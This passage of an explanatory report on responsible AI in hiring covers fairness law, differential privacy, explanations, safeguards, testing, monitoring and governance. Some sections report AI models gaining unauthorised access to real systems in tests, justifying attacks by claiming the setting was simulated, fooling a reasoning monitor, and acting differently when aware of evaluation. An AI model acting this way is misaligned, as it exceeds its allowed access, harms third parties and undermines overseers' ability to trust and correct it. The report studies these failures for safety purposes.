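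The company could reach the same impact ratio by passing 25 fewer people from group A, which would help nobody in group B. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down" and objects that fairness researchers rarely do the analysis needed to justify it. An auditor who sees only the ratio cannot tell whether the company levelled down, so the company should also report both groups' selection rates.

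### The legal difficulty with separate thresholds

In the United States, separate thresholds by race or sex are probably illegal in hiring. A provision added to *Title 42* of the U.S. Code in 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The same section makes employers liable for an unjustified disparate impact, so they may have to reduce a disparity without using the simplest method. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) suggests that employers might even have a legal duty to use correction techniques once these are readily available, because the law also covers disparities that an employer could have avoided. Reweighing and training constraints can use group membership during training only, so the ban on different cutoffs applies less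 clearly to them, but it is still arguable that they "otherwise alter the results".

Withholding group membership from a model is ineffective, according to Hardt and colleagues, because the model can often infer the group from other details. On a CV, these might include a women's college or a long career break. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) describes withholding this information as regulating an algorithm's inputs, whereas a quota regulates its outputs.

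EU law is less settled. The EU's Court of Justice has ruled against giving women automatic priority over equally qualified men, but it accepted a policy that let an employer consider reasons specific to an individual man. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, conclude that fairness corrections would probably fail this test if the court treated them as quotas. They argue that many corrections should instead count as preventing discrimination, because the data and the model were never neutral. For example, the dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others. The institute replied that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze was obliged to act.

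*Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) takes the opposite view, that the corrections researchers propose often depart from equal treatment. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) leaves open whether adjusting thresholds is lawful only when it equalises the chances of equally qualified people. That condition would matter here because the tool already passes 80% of qualified applicants in both groups. Lowering the threshold for group B would look like preferential treatment unless the company could show that its definition of "qualified" was unfair. Even then, correcting the definition for everyone would be better.

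### Protecting personal data with differential privacy

Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, and statistics or models made from such data can reveal something about individuals. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what the company releases. Engineers put the data through a procedure that adds random noise, and the output is an approximate answer with a mathematical guarantee. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

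Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 1, the limit is 2.7 times, and if ε is 5, it is 148 times, which gives little protection. A smaller epsilon gives more privacy but needs more noise, which makes results less accurate. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up, because the mathematics does not determine the right value.

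Suppose the company wants to know how many of its 600 applicants are disabled without learning whether any particular applicant is. Each applicant tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A disabled applicant then has a 75% chance of answering yes, and a non-disabled applicant has a 25% chance. The first probability is three times the second, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. If a tenth of applicants are disabled, a yes raises the chance that a particular person is disabled only from 10% to 25%.

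The company can still estimate the total. If 180 people (30%) answer yes, it subtracts the 25% who would do so even if nobody were disabled and doubles the remainder, which gives 10%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. But the noise almost hides the bias the company was looking for. If disabled applicants are 14 points less likely to pass, the gap between those who answered yes and those who answered no will be only about three points, which is within chance variation for 600 people. The company therefore still has to trade privacy against fairness, and it does so through its choice of epsilon.

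Engineers can also train a model with differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding noise. *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization* (2019) explains how to do this when training also includes a fairness constraint. Repeated releases weaken the guarantee because their epsilons add up. Releasing ten statistics at an epsilon of 0.1 each guarantees only a combined epsilon of 1. Differential privacy does not prevent a recruiter from opening an applicant's file, or a model from learning a general pattern, such as that people with career breaks leave sooner, and applying it to someone whose record was never in the data.

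### Explaining outputs

According to the European Commission, the 2019 guidelines require explanations adapted to their recipients. A rejected applicant may want to know what to change, while a recruiter wants to know whether to trust the score and an engineer is looking for faults. Feature attribution, a common technical method, is most useful to the engineer. It divides a model's score for one applicant among that applicant's details.

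One version uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Suppose an average profile scores 50. Changing only its work experience to match this applicant's raises the score to 62, and adding only the applicant's career gap lowers it to 46. With both changes, the score is 54. Experience therefore adds 12 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after the gap, an average of 10. The gap subtracts 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, an average of 6. The Shapley values are these averages, +10 for experience and −6 for the gap, and they add up to the difference between 50 and 54.

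The arithmetic is correct, but an applicant could easily misunderstand it. Removing the gap would raise this applicant's score to 62, a gain of eight points, not six. The figures also depend on which profile counts as average. With 20 details there are about a million combinations, so software usually tests a sample, including combinations no real person has. An attribution can also hide discrimination. If the model has learned to mark down women through their career gaps, the explanation will attribute the loss to the gap and none of it to sex.

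A list of scores for individual words is not much help in explaining a large language model that reads a whole CV. It is easier to ask the model for its reasons or to read the reasoning it writes before answering. Research from 2026 gives good reason for caution about both. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines tests in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In July, Anthropic had concluded from the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described a simulation, that they seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It now regrets making such strong claims on that basis.

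Anthropic's researchers changed their minds after restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in the record, with the evidence edited. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence without the task that came before it were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Measurements of the model's internal activity weakly suggested that it was sometimes less certain than its written statements implied.

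Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found something similar in a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated repeats, the model often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

These experiments used long hacking exercises, so we cannot infer from them how often a CV screener gives a false reason. But an auditor can use the same method, rerunning the model with edited evidence, to check a stated reason for rejection.

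### Constraining behaviour

The simplest constraint is ordinary code that limits which actions a system may take. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks actions the programmer did not foresee. The screening tool, for example, might be allowed only to read a CV and store a score. This works well for actions that a programmer can name precisely, but not for a broad requirement such as "do not discriminate".

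Developers can train a language model to follow rules of that sort by using written principles. In one common procedure, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits the principles better, and further training rewards the kind of answer it picks. The trained model tends to follow the rules, but it can fail to do so in situations unlike those in training.

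Under one of Anthropic's written rules, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) cites figures that Anthropic published for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a reviewing model judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic should also have reported how much the behaviour changed and whether it improved or worsened. Some of those choices may have been harmless, so 43% is not a failure rate, but the rule clearly does not have its full intended effect.

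A company that builds its screening tool on another firm's model usually cannot retrain that model, but it can add rules to the instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gives several examples for models that screen applicants. One reminds the model that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and another warns against favouring any racial group. Such instructions are easy to add but may not work, so the company should compare the results with and without them.

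Filters are separate programs that inspect what goes into a model or comes out of it. An input filter could look for hidden instructions in CVs, and an output filter could block a rejection letter that mentions an applicant's health. Filters miss some cases and wrongly flag others. If three of 600 CVs contain hidden instructions, a filter that catches all three and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about nine CVs, six of them from honest applicants. Someone has to read every flagged CV so that the filter doesn't exclude honest applicants.

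The Claude models in the cybersecurity tests ran, as is standard for such tests, without the filters that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic later checked three of the incidents and found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. A monitor that reads the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is a good reason to have at least one safeguard that looks only at actions.

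Limited permissions are especially important for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using other software. An agent that arranges interviews needs access to recruiters' calendars but not their email passwords. It could be allowed to draft rejection letters but not send them, and be required to ask a person to approve anything that is hard to undo. These limits reduce the damage from a mistake even if training and filters have failed. They also make the agent less useful, so there will be pressure to relax them, and they don't work if an administrator sets them up wrongly.

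### Testing and red-teaming before release

One simple fairness test is to give a hiring tool pairs of CVs that differ in only one detail. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran this test on 14 language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, using real American advertisements for entry-level jobs. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer yes or no on whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

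GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave yes answers for White names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after adjusting for the number of models tested. A correction designed for GPT-3.5-turbo could therefore have made a newer model less fair.

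The study also shows that such a test has to be large. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers to the two candidates in only 5.8% of pairs, so a company that tried 100 pairs would see about six differences, far too few to detect a gap of two points. The results cover only race and gender, so the same models might still treat older applicants or people with career gaps unfairly.

Red teams look for failures that the standard tests do not cover. They produce a list of faults, and an empty list may only mean that the team lacked time or imagination. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, adversarial audits (a form of red-teaming), and monitoring during training and use, and discusses where each falls short.

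Tests of powerful agents can also cause harm. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

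Anthropic blames its models for recklessness and biased reasoning, but also believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. TechSpot reported that the set-up resulted from a misunderstanding, and that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security". These were organisational failures, since people had to agree on who would isolate the environment, who would check it and what the models could attack. Brey, Lundgren and colleagues argue more generally in *Guidelines for the Ethical Development of AI and Big Data Systems* that responsible development depends on company structure, policy and support from society, as well as on development methods.

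The response was largely organisational too. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. Staff discovered the missing transcripts only while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

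The incident at AISI had a different cause. The testers there had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI (2026) has since tightened its security and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model misbehaves.

Anthropic's usual checks before release had not shown that behaviour this serious was possible. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers still count such behaviour as important evidence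 of a fault, although one could argue that it reveals little about how the models would act in real situations. The recommendation seems sensible, since Mythos 5 had also justified attacks on real systems by stating that the environment was simulated.

Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI found that the model had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This does not prove that the model behaved differently as a result. In tests of two earlier models, AISI found no unprompted attempts to sabotage safety research. It welcomed the result but could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested, and it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

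Unlike a conventional scoring model, a screening tool built on a language model might recognise that it is being tested, particularly if its testers use names from well-known discrimination studies, as Gao and colleagues did. Testers can reduce this problem by using realistic CVs and changing less conspicuous details. Their findings protect applicants only if someone has the authority to delay the release.

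### Monitoring after release

Even a good test covers only the tool version and applicants included in it, so after release engineers can record the tool's inputs and scores and compare them with those from the test period. The population stability index is a common measure of change. To calculate it, engineers multiply the change in each category's share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then add the results. If the share of applicants with career gaps rises from 20% to 40%, the share without them falls from 80% to 60%, and the index is 0.2 × ln(2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.75), or about 0.20. Analysts often investigate values above 0.1 and treat 0.25 as a major shift.

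The index detects a change in applicants but cannot show whether the scores are still accurate. To check that, the employer has to wait and see how well the people it hired do their jobs. Each group's selection rate is available straight away, so engineers can track the impact ratio every month, although small monthly numbers will cause false alarms.

A tool's behaviour can also change while the applicants stay the same. If the supplier switches to a newer language model, the direction of bias may reverse, as it did between the model generations that Gao and colleagues tested. The company should therefore repeat the paired CV test after every switch, and its contract should require the supplier to announce them in advance.

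Agents need closer supervision because they act between human checks. Developers commonly use one language model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and to block dangerous steps. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies, but warns that many of the techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. A monitor that worked on last year's model may not work on its replacement, so a company that changes models has to retest the monitor too.

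Monitoring also produces reports that somebody has to assess and, in serious cases, disclose. In September 2026, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases (Chan, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*). On a smaller scale, the maker of a screening tool could tell employers when it finds a fault and which past rankings the fault may have affected, so that they can reconsider rejected applicants.

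## Organisational methods: responsibility, review, training and participation

Two weeks before the screening tool's next release, an engineer tests it on 200 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one in each pair shows a one-year career break. The CVs with the break score six points lower on average, and the company's own limit is two. The company's response depends on who hears about the result, whether they understand it and whether any of them can stop the release.

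Most of what researchers know about these arrangements comes from asking people who work in companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with 27 participants on average. Another 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, sometimes alongside interviews. Only three studies observed people in their workplaces, and only two were controlled experiments. Nine included participants from Asia. The studies therefore provide good evidence of Western practitioners' experiences, but weak evidence that any particular method makes a system fairer.

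The reviewers, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, found improvement. In the early studies, fairness testing usually depended on a few enthusiasts or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, many practitioners have described dedicated jobs, established test procedures and written company policies. In one study, 26 people interviewed in both 2020 and 2023 reported that AI ethics had become a more important issue. But more than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give this work lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also report that even the people assigned to it lack expertise, and over 100 report that the available tools and guidelines are too abstract.

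### From the engineer to the person who can stop the release

The company needs to name one person who answers for the tool's fairness, and to write down how a concern reaches that person. The route might look like this:

| Who | What this person decides | When the concern goes further |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Whether the result holds up when the test is repeated | The penalty is still above two points |
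| Product manager | Who works on a correction | The correction would miss the release date |
| Head of AI risk (the named person) | Whether to hold the release | Someone wants to release anyway |
| Chief executive | Whether to lift the hold, giving written reasons | Always: the board of directors receives the reasons |

The engineer first has to translate the result, because "six points" means little to a manager. Suppose that 15 of every 600 applicants fail only because of the penalty. The engineer can then report that 15 people lose their chance of an interview because of the fault. According to Deng and colleagues, this translation often goes wrong. Engineers have rarely learned to present fairness results to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to turn policies into instructions for engineers.

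The route is most likely to fail at the product manager, because a delay may lose the company a customer and the manager a bonus. The engineer therefore needs permission to go straight to the head of AI risk, for instance if nothing has happened after two working days. The release should also stay on hold until someone lifts the hold. If it goes ahead unless a meeting stops it, a faulty tool can reach customers because nobody found time to meet.

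A named person responsible for a system can change the release date, the staffing of a correction and whether a version is released, but only if that person has power as well as a title. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) cites research on ethics staff who relied on diplomacy because they lacked formal authority, and who took personal risks when they pressed a point. Deng and colleagues report that such posts often lack job security. In regulated fields, including human resources, they found companies that formally required fairness testing but rarely gave it systematic support or qualified staff.

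An internal reporting route is also useless if the people at the top already know about the problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only when it detected an official inspection. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) recounts that software engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities. Some of the studies in the 2026 review recommend a protected way to report concerns outside the company, but it is still unclear who would support the people who use it.

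### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct, if it works, acts earlier, by influencing whether the engineer runs the test at all and whether they mention a bad result. McNamara and colleagues tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they were starting as lead developer at a company. They told a random half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of which came from real dilemmas that developers had posted online.

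The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. This is the most direct evidence on codes in software development, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a gap on a single question had to be about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant. On a question about collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who saw the code chose one option, compared with 46% of those who did not. A gap of that size would matter if it were real. The comparison group had also heard an appeal to ethics, so the experiment shows only that the code added little to a general reminder. In other fields, several earlier studies found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two found no effect.

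Learning about real scandals may influence engineers more than a list of rules does. Nineteen of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them was willing to write software that cheats an inspection. The other students were significantly more willing. The scandal may not explain the difference, because students who follow such news may differ from their classmates in other ways. Still, teaching engineers about real hiring tools that went wrong would take little effort.

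A code can also give an engineer grounds to refuse an instruction, but only if the company protects people who invoke it. For the screening tool, promising that nobody will suffer for reporting a failed test would probably help more than adding more principles.

### Ethics boards and release reviews

An ethics board considers difficult cases and either advises managers or decides for them. It can change what the company sells, for example by refusing to let employers use the screening tool to choose staff for redundancy. A release review is narrower and requires someone to approve each version before customers receive it. The reviewers could reject the version with the career-break penalty, or approve it on condition that the engineers withhold employment dates from the model and repeat the paired test.

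Deng and colleagues found that more companies now have steering committees and oversight boards with members from several departments. Some researchers propose going further, with "algorithm review boards" that are modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects and would give outside experts and users a regular say. Such boards are rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority, money or a connection to the development teams.

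Authority is probably the most important of these. If a board can only advise, its influence depends on managers accepting its advice. If managers also choose which cases it sees, it will miss those they would rather not discuss. Speed is another difficulty, because a board that meets four times a year cannot review a tool that changes every week. It needs to delegate routine approvals and set rules for which changes come back to it. The company could require a full review whenever it switches to a new language model or a test result exceeds a set limit.

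### Authority over release at AI laboratories

The leading AI developers now review training and internal use as well as release, because a model can do damage before any customer has access to it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model must pass a review before moving from one stage to the next. During research, models train without an internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has connected anyway, the job stops automatically, and a separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

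A fast stop is useful only if someone is willing to order it. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a further reason for the pause, early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's risk framework.

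The following month, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the ideal as a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because the way new abilities emerge in AI models makes an equally rigorous argument difficult.

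Anthropic has delayed training without an incident to prompt it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

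These decisions show that an internal review can have real authority, even over a company's most valuable project. But both companies made the decisions themselves and could decide differently next time. Mowshowitz (2026), who considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, but adds that at other times it does not.

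Outside pressure on these decisions is growing but limited. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit not to put a model on the market if they find its risks unacceptable. Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026), in *Global AI Governance Overview*, explain that the signatories also decide what counts as acceptable, so a company could keep this commitment by setting a lenient standard. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces a pilot in which four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Deng and colleagues warn in general terms that evaluators whom a company funds or commissions are not fully independent, because the company controls the terms.

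The maker of a screening tool can copy the stages on a small scale by trying each version first on old applications, then with a few recruiters who do not act on the scores, and finally with customers. A named person would approve each step.

### Impact assessment

An impact assessment asks what a system could do to people, and it can change whether the company builds the tool, which uses it forbids and which safeguards it pays for. The international standard ISO/IEC 42005:2025 gives guidance on how to organise one. Its main steps are roughly these:

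1. **Fit the assessment into existing work.** The organisation documents its process, connects it to other procedures such as risk management, and decides when to carry out an assessment and when to repeat it.
2. **Set the scope and assign responsibility.** It decides which system and uses to cover, who does the work and who must contribute.
3. **Set thresholds.** It defines which uses are sensitive or restricted, and how to grade the seriousness of an effect.
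4. **Carry out the assessment.** The team describes the system, its purpose, data, model and setting, and identifies the people it affects. It then considers likely benefits and harms, including those from failure and foreseeable misuse.
5. **Analyse and respond.** It judges the results and chooses measures to reduce harm or increase benefit.
6. **Record, report and approve.** Someone with authority accepts the assessment or sends it back.
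7. **Monitor and review.** The organisation checks whether the assessment still holds as the system and its use change.

For the screening tool, the list of affected people would include applicants with career breaks, and foreseeable misuse would include an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. If the company classed such rejections as a restricted use, it would have to decide whether to block them in the software or forbid them in the contract. The career-break fault would trigger a new review, because the assessment had assumed a penalty of at most two points.

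The standard does not define how much harm is too much, which is a common weakness. Kyrychenko and colleagues examined more than 40 regulatory documents, including ISO/IEC 42005, and concluded that risk assessment frameworks are detailed about structure but give too little guidance on how to do the work. A more specific template may help. One study in the 2026 review developed an impact assessment template with AI developers and compliance specialists, who found it usable in their existing work and consistent with the AI Act. But their approval does not show that the template leads to better decisions.

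An assessment also fails if it comes too late. Once a company has signed contracts and announced a release date, its staff can still add a warning to the user manual, but they are unlikely to conclude that it should abandon the tool.

### Documentation and internal audit

Documentation affects decisions that other people make later. The head of AI risk can check the engineer's finding against a record of the paired test, and a colleague can use a record of each version to find out when the penalty appeared. Studies from before 2023 often found no such records. Deng and colleagues report that some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation, but teams still follow different standards, do not know who owns a document and cannot keep up with rapid changes to the model.

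Engineers put more effort into records that help them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos ran a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 with eight members of a start-up's development team. The participants worked through 14 requirements from the AI Act, listed what they already did, proposed actions and charted those actions by effort and impact. The researchers then followed the work for eight weeks.

The team welcomed automatic logging because it had already wanted a way to trace faults that customers reported. It found that it already met some other requirements, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI. The developers considered technical documentation and formal risk management high effort and low impact, because they thought these served auditors rather than users or themselves. They judged technical documentation to have "negligible" benefit beyond compliance.

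The study covered one small company whose products were not high-risk under the Act, and one of the researchers was also the company's AI governance officer. His colleagues may have judged his workshop more favourably than strangers would have. The finding about documentation is still credible, because it was not one a governance officer would hope for. But it doesn't justify dropping the records engineers dislike, because an applicant who suspects discrimination needs evidence that outsiders can check, even if producing it doesn't help the developers.

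An internal audit can address the procedure that allowed the fault as well as the fault itself. Here, the auditor might ask why the paired test took place only two weeks before the release, and whether earlier versions had the same penalty.

In the best-known case study, Mökander and Floridi followed the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca for twelve months as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit, which compares a company's conduct with ethical principles. According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos's summary, the main obstacles were organisational: harmonising standards, settling the scope of the audit, and handling communication and change. These problems are common in large companies, where departments buy and build their own software and may not agree on what counts as AI. The study is useful evidence about what an audit requires, but it covers one company without a comparison,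 so it cannot show whether audits improve the systems.

An internal auditor also needs independence and access to data. If the auditor reports to the head of product, an unwelcome finding may not reach anyone else. The maker of the screening tool may not have the data to calculate selection rates by group, because employers hold the applicants' details. Deng and colleagues say this problem is growing as companies assemble systems from other firms' models and data. The contract with each employer should therefore specify who calculates the rates and who sees the results.

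### Training

Training can change whether an engineer recognises the career-break penalty as a problem and which correction they try. Lack of training leads to mistakes. In one study in the 2026 review, practitioners relied on deleting sex from the data, which is ineffective. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Because the measures conflict, anyone who tries enough of them will probably find one that makes their model look fair.

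*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) proposes a three-hour training session that consists mostly of practice. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven spend 90 minutes on a realistic case. They pick out the most serious concerns, connect each to one of the seven European requirements and choose measures from a list that labels each as organisational, technical or both. If time remains, they look for conflicts between the measures. The groups then defend their choices to one another. In early trials, participants struggled to connect concerns to requirements. This seems understandable, since a concern about monitoring workers could belong under privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency.

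The session starts from a checklist, and critics object that checklists encourage people to think they have finished once they have ticked every box. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* answers that its list is deliberately incomplete and meant to start a discussion. That is reasonable in a classroom with a facilitator, but people working to a deadline may well tick the boxes and skip the discussion.

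The start-up's workshop was also a form of training, and some participants changed their views. One wrote afterwards that governance now seemed less like a "necessary evil". Yet seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time and resources. Training fails when people have no time to use it. Studies in the 2026 review recommend mentoring and groups where colleagues share problems. These may last longer than a single course because people can ask for help when a real case comes up. For the screening tool, a data scientist could help the engineer work out whether hiding employment dates removes the penalty.

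### Participation by affected people

Applicants know things about the tool's effects that its makers do not. Someone who spent a year caring for a parent can explain the gap in their CV and what it does or doesn't reveal about their ability to do the job. Such explanations could change how the company defines "qualified", what limits it sets and which faults it treats as urgent. One survey in the 2026 review found that a representative sample of Americans gave more weight to transparency, accountability and privacy than AI practitioners did, so developers cannot assume that their priorities match those of the people affected.

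Companies consult users more than they used to, especially in testing, but Deng and colleagues found that this usually happens late and indirectly, through researchers who study how people use a product. By then the main features are fixed, so users can report faults but not question the design. Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups, partly because of limits on collecting demographic data, and managers hesitate to show unfinished systems to outsiders.

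Hiring tools pose an additional difficulty because their users are recruiters and their customers are employers. A vendor can consult both groups thoroughly without speaking to an applicant. Applicants have no contract with the vendor and may never learn that its tool scored them. Those who complain risk annoying an employer they still hope to work for.

The people who label training data are in a similar position. They may notice that the instructions reward unbroken careers, but they often work through an outside supplier under tight deadlines and have few ways to raise a concern. The company could give them a contact outside the supplier. It could also pay a group of applicants, including people with career breaks and disabled people, to comment before it sets its limits. It should then tell the applicants which suggestions it rejected and why. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether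 the consultation was just publicity, and the applicants have little reason to take part again.

### Ethics washing and the case for routine

All these methods can be criticised as ethics washing, which means adopting ethical procedures mainly for appearances. Outside critics make this criticism, and practitioners in many of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed also worried that their own work was turning into box-ticking. Some studies describe companies that adopted fairness or transparency tools largely for public relations.

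The history of employment law makes the worry more serious for a hiring tool. The review discusses research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on how American companies responded to anti-discrimination law by building up their human resources departments. The new procedures could become detached from real reform. Related legal research found that courts may treat procedures as evidence of care even when the underlying practices have not changed. On this view, an ethics board could leave applicants worse off than no board, because it would help the company defend a discriminatory tool.

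Routines are worth having even when the motives behind them are mixed. People get better at fairness testing by doing it regularly, and in one recent study testing had become a habit for some developers whose employers supported it. Routines also leave records. If the chief executive lifts the hold on the screening tool in writing, and a rejected applicant sues a year later, the company cannot plausibly claim it did not know about the 15 people in every 600.

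The argument about skill is only partly convincing. Practice helps if someone corrects mistakes, but the practitioners who ran every measure in the package were also following a routine, and they learned from it to find a flattering number. The argument about records is stronger, but if written concerns can be used against a company, its lawyers may advise engineers to raise them by telephone. People can therefore be held to account through records only if someone outside the company can demand them and missing records count against the company.

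The law can provide both conditions. Deng and colleagues found that regulation, even if only expected, is one of the most effective arguments for getting money and staff for this work. They recommend rules that make organisations justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of filling in rigid templates. Amodei proposes in his essay that compliance with AI legislation should not by itself protect a company from liability for harm, which would help with Edelman's problem. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think that liability alone would not be enough.

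The reply to the charge therefore seems right for routines that can stop a release, but mostly wrong for others. An employer choosing a screening tool can find out whether the supplier's review has this power by asking how many releases it delayed or changed in the past year, and why. If there were none, the engineers may have corrected every fault before the review, but then the supplier should be able to produce the failed tests.

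## The lifecycle: when each method has to act

The maker of the screening tool found the career-break penalty two weeks before a release, when its engineers still had time to withhold employment dates from the tool and repeat the test. If they had found that the tool was predicting the wrong thing, two weeks would not have been enough to fix it. Lifecycle models divide a system's life into stages, which helps an organisation use each method while the decision it affects can still be changed.

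### The stages in the main models

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published an influential definition of the AI lifecycle in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024). The definition lists seven phases: planning and design, collecting and processing data, building a model or adapting an existing one, testing, making the system available, operating and monitoring it, and retiring it. The phases often repeat and need not follow in order. An organisation may decide to retire a system at any point during its operation.

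An earlier version, which JD Supra's *AI Watch* quotes, had only four phases and combined planning, data and model-building in one. The longer list is more useful for ethics because someone now has to account for the data separately. It also includes adapting an existing model, which is how a small company would probably build a screening tool today.

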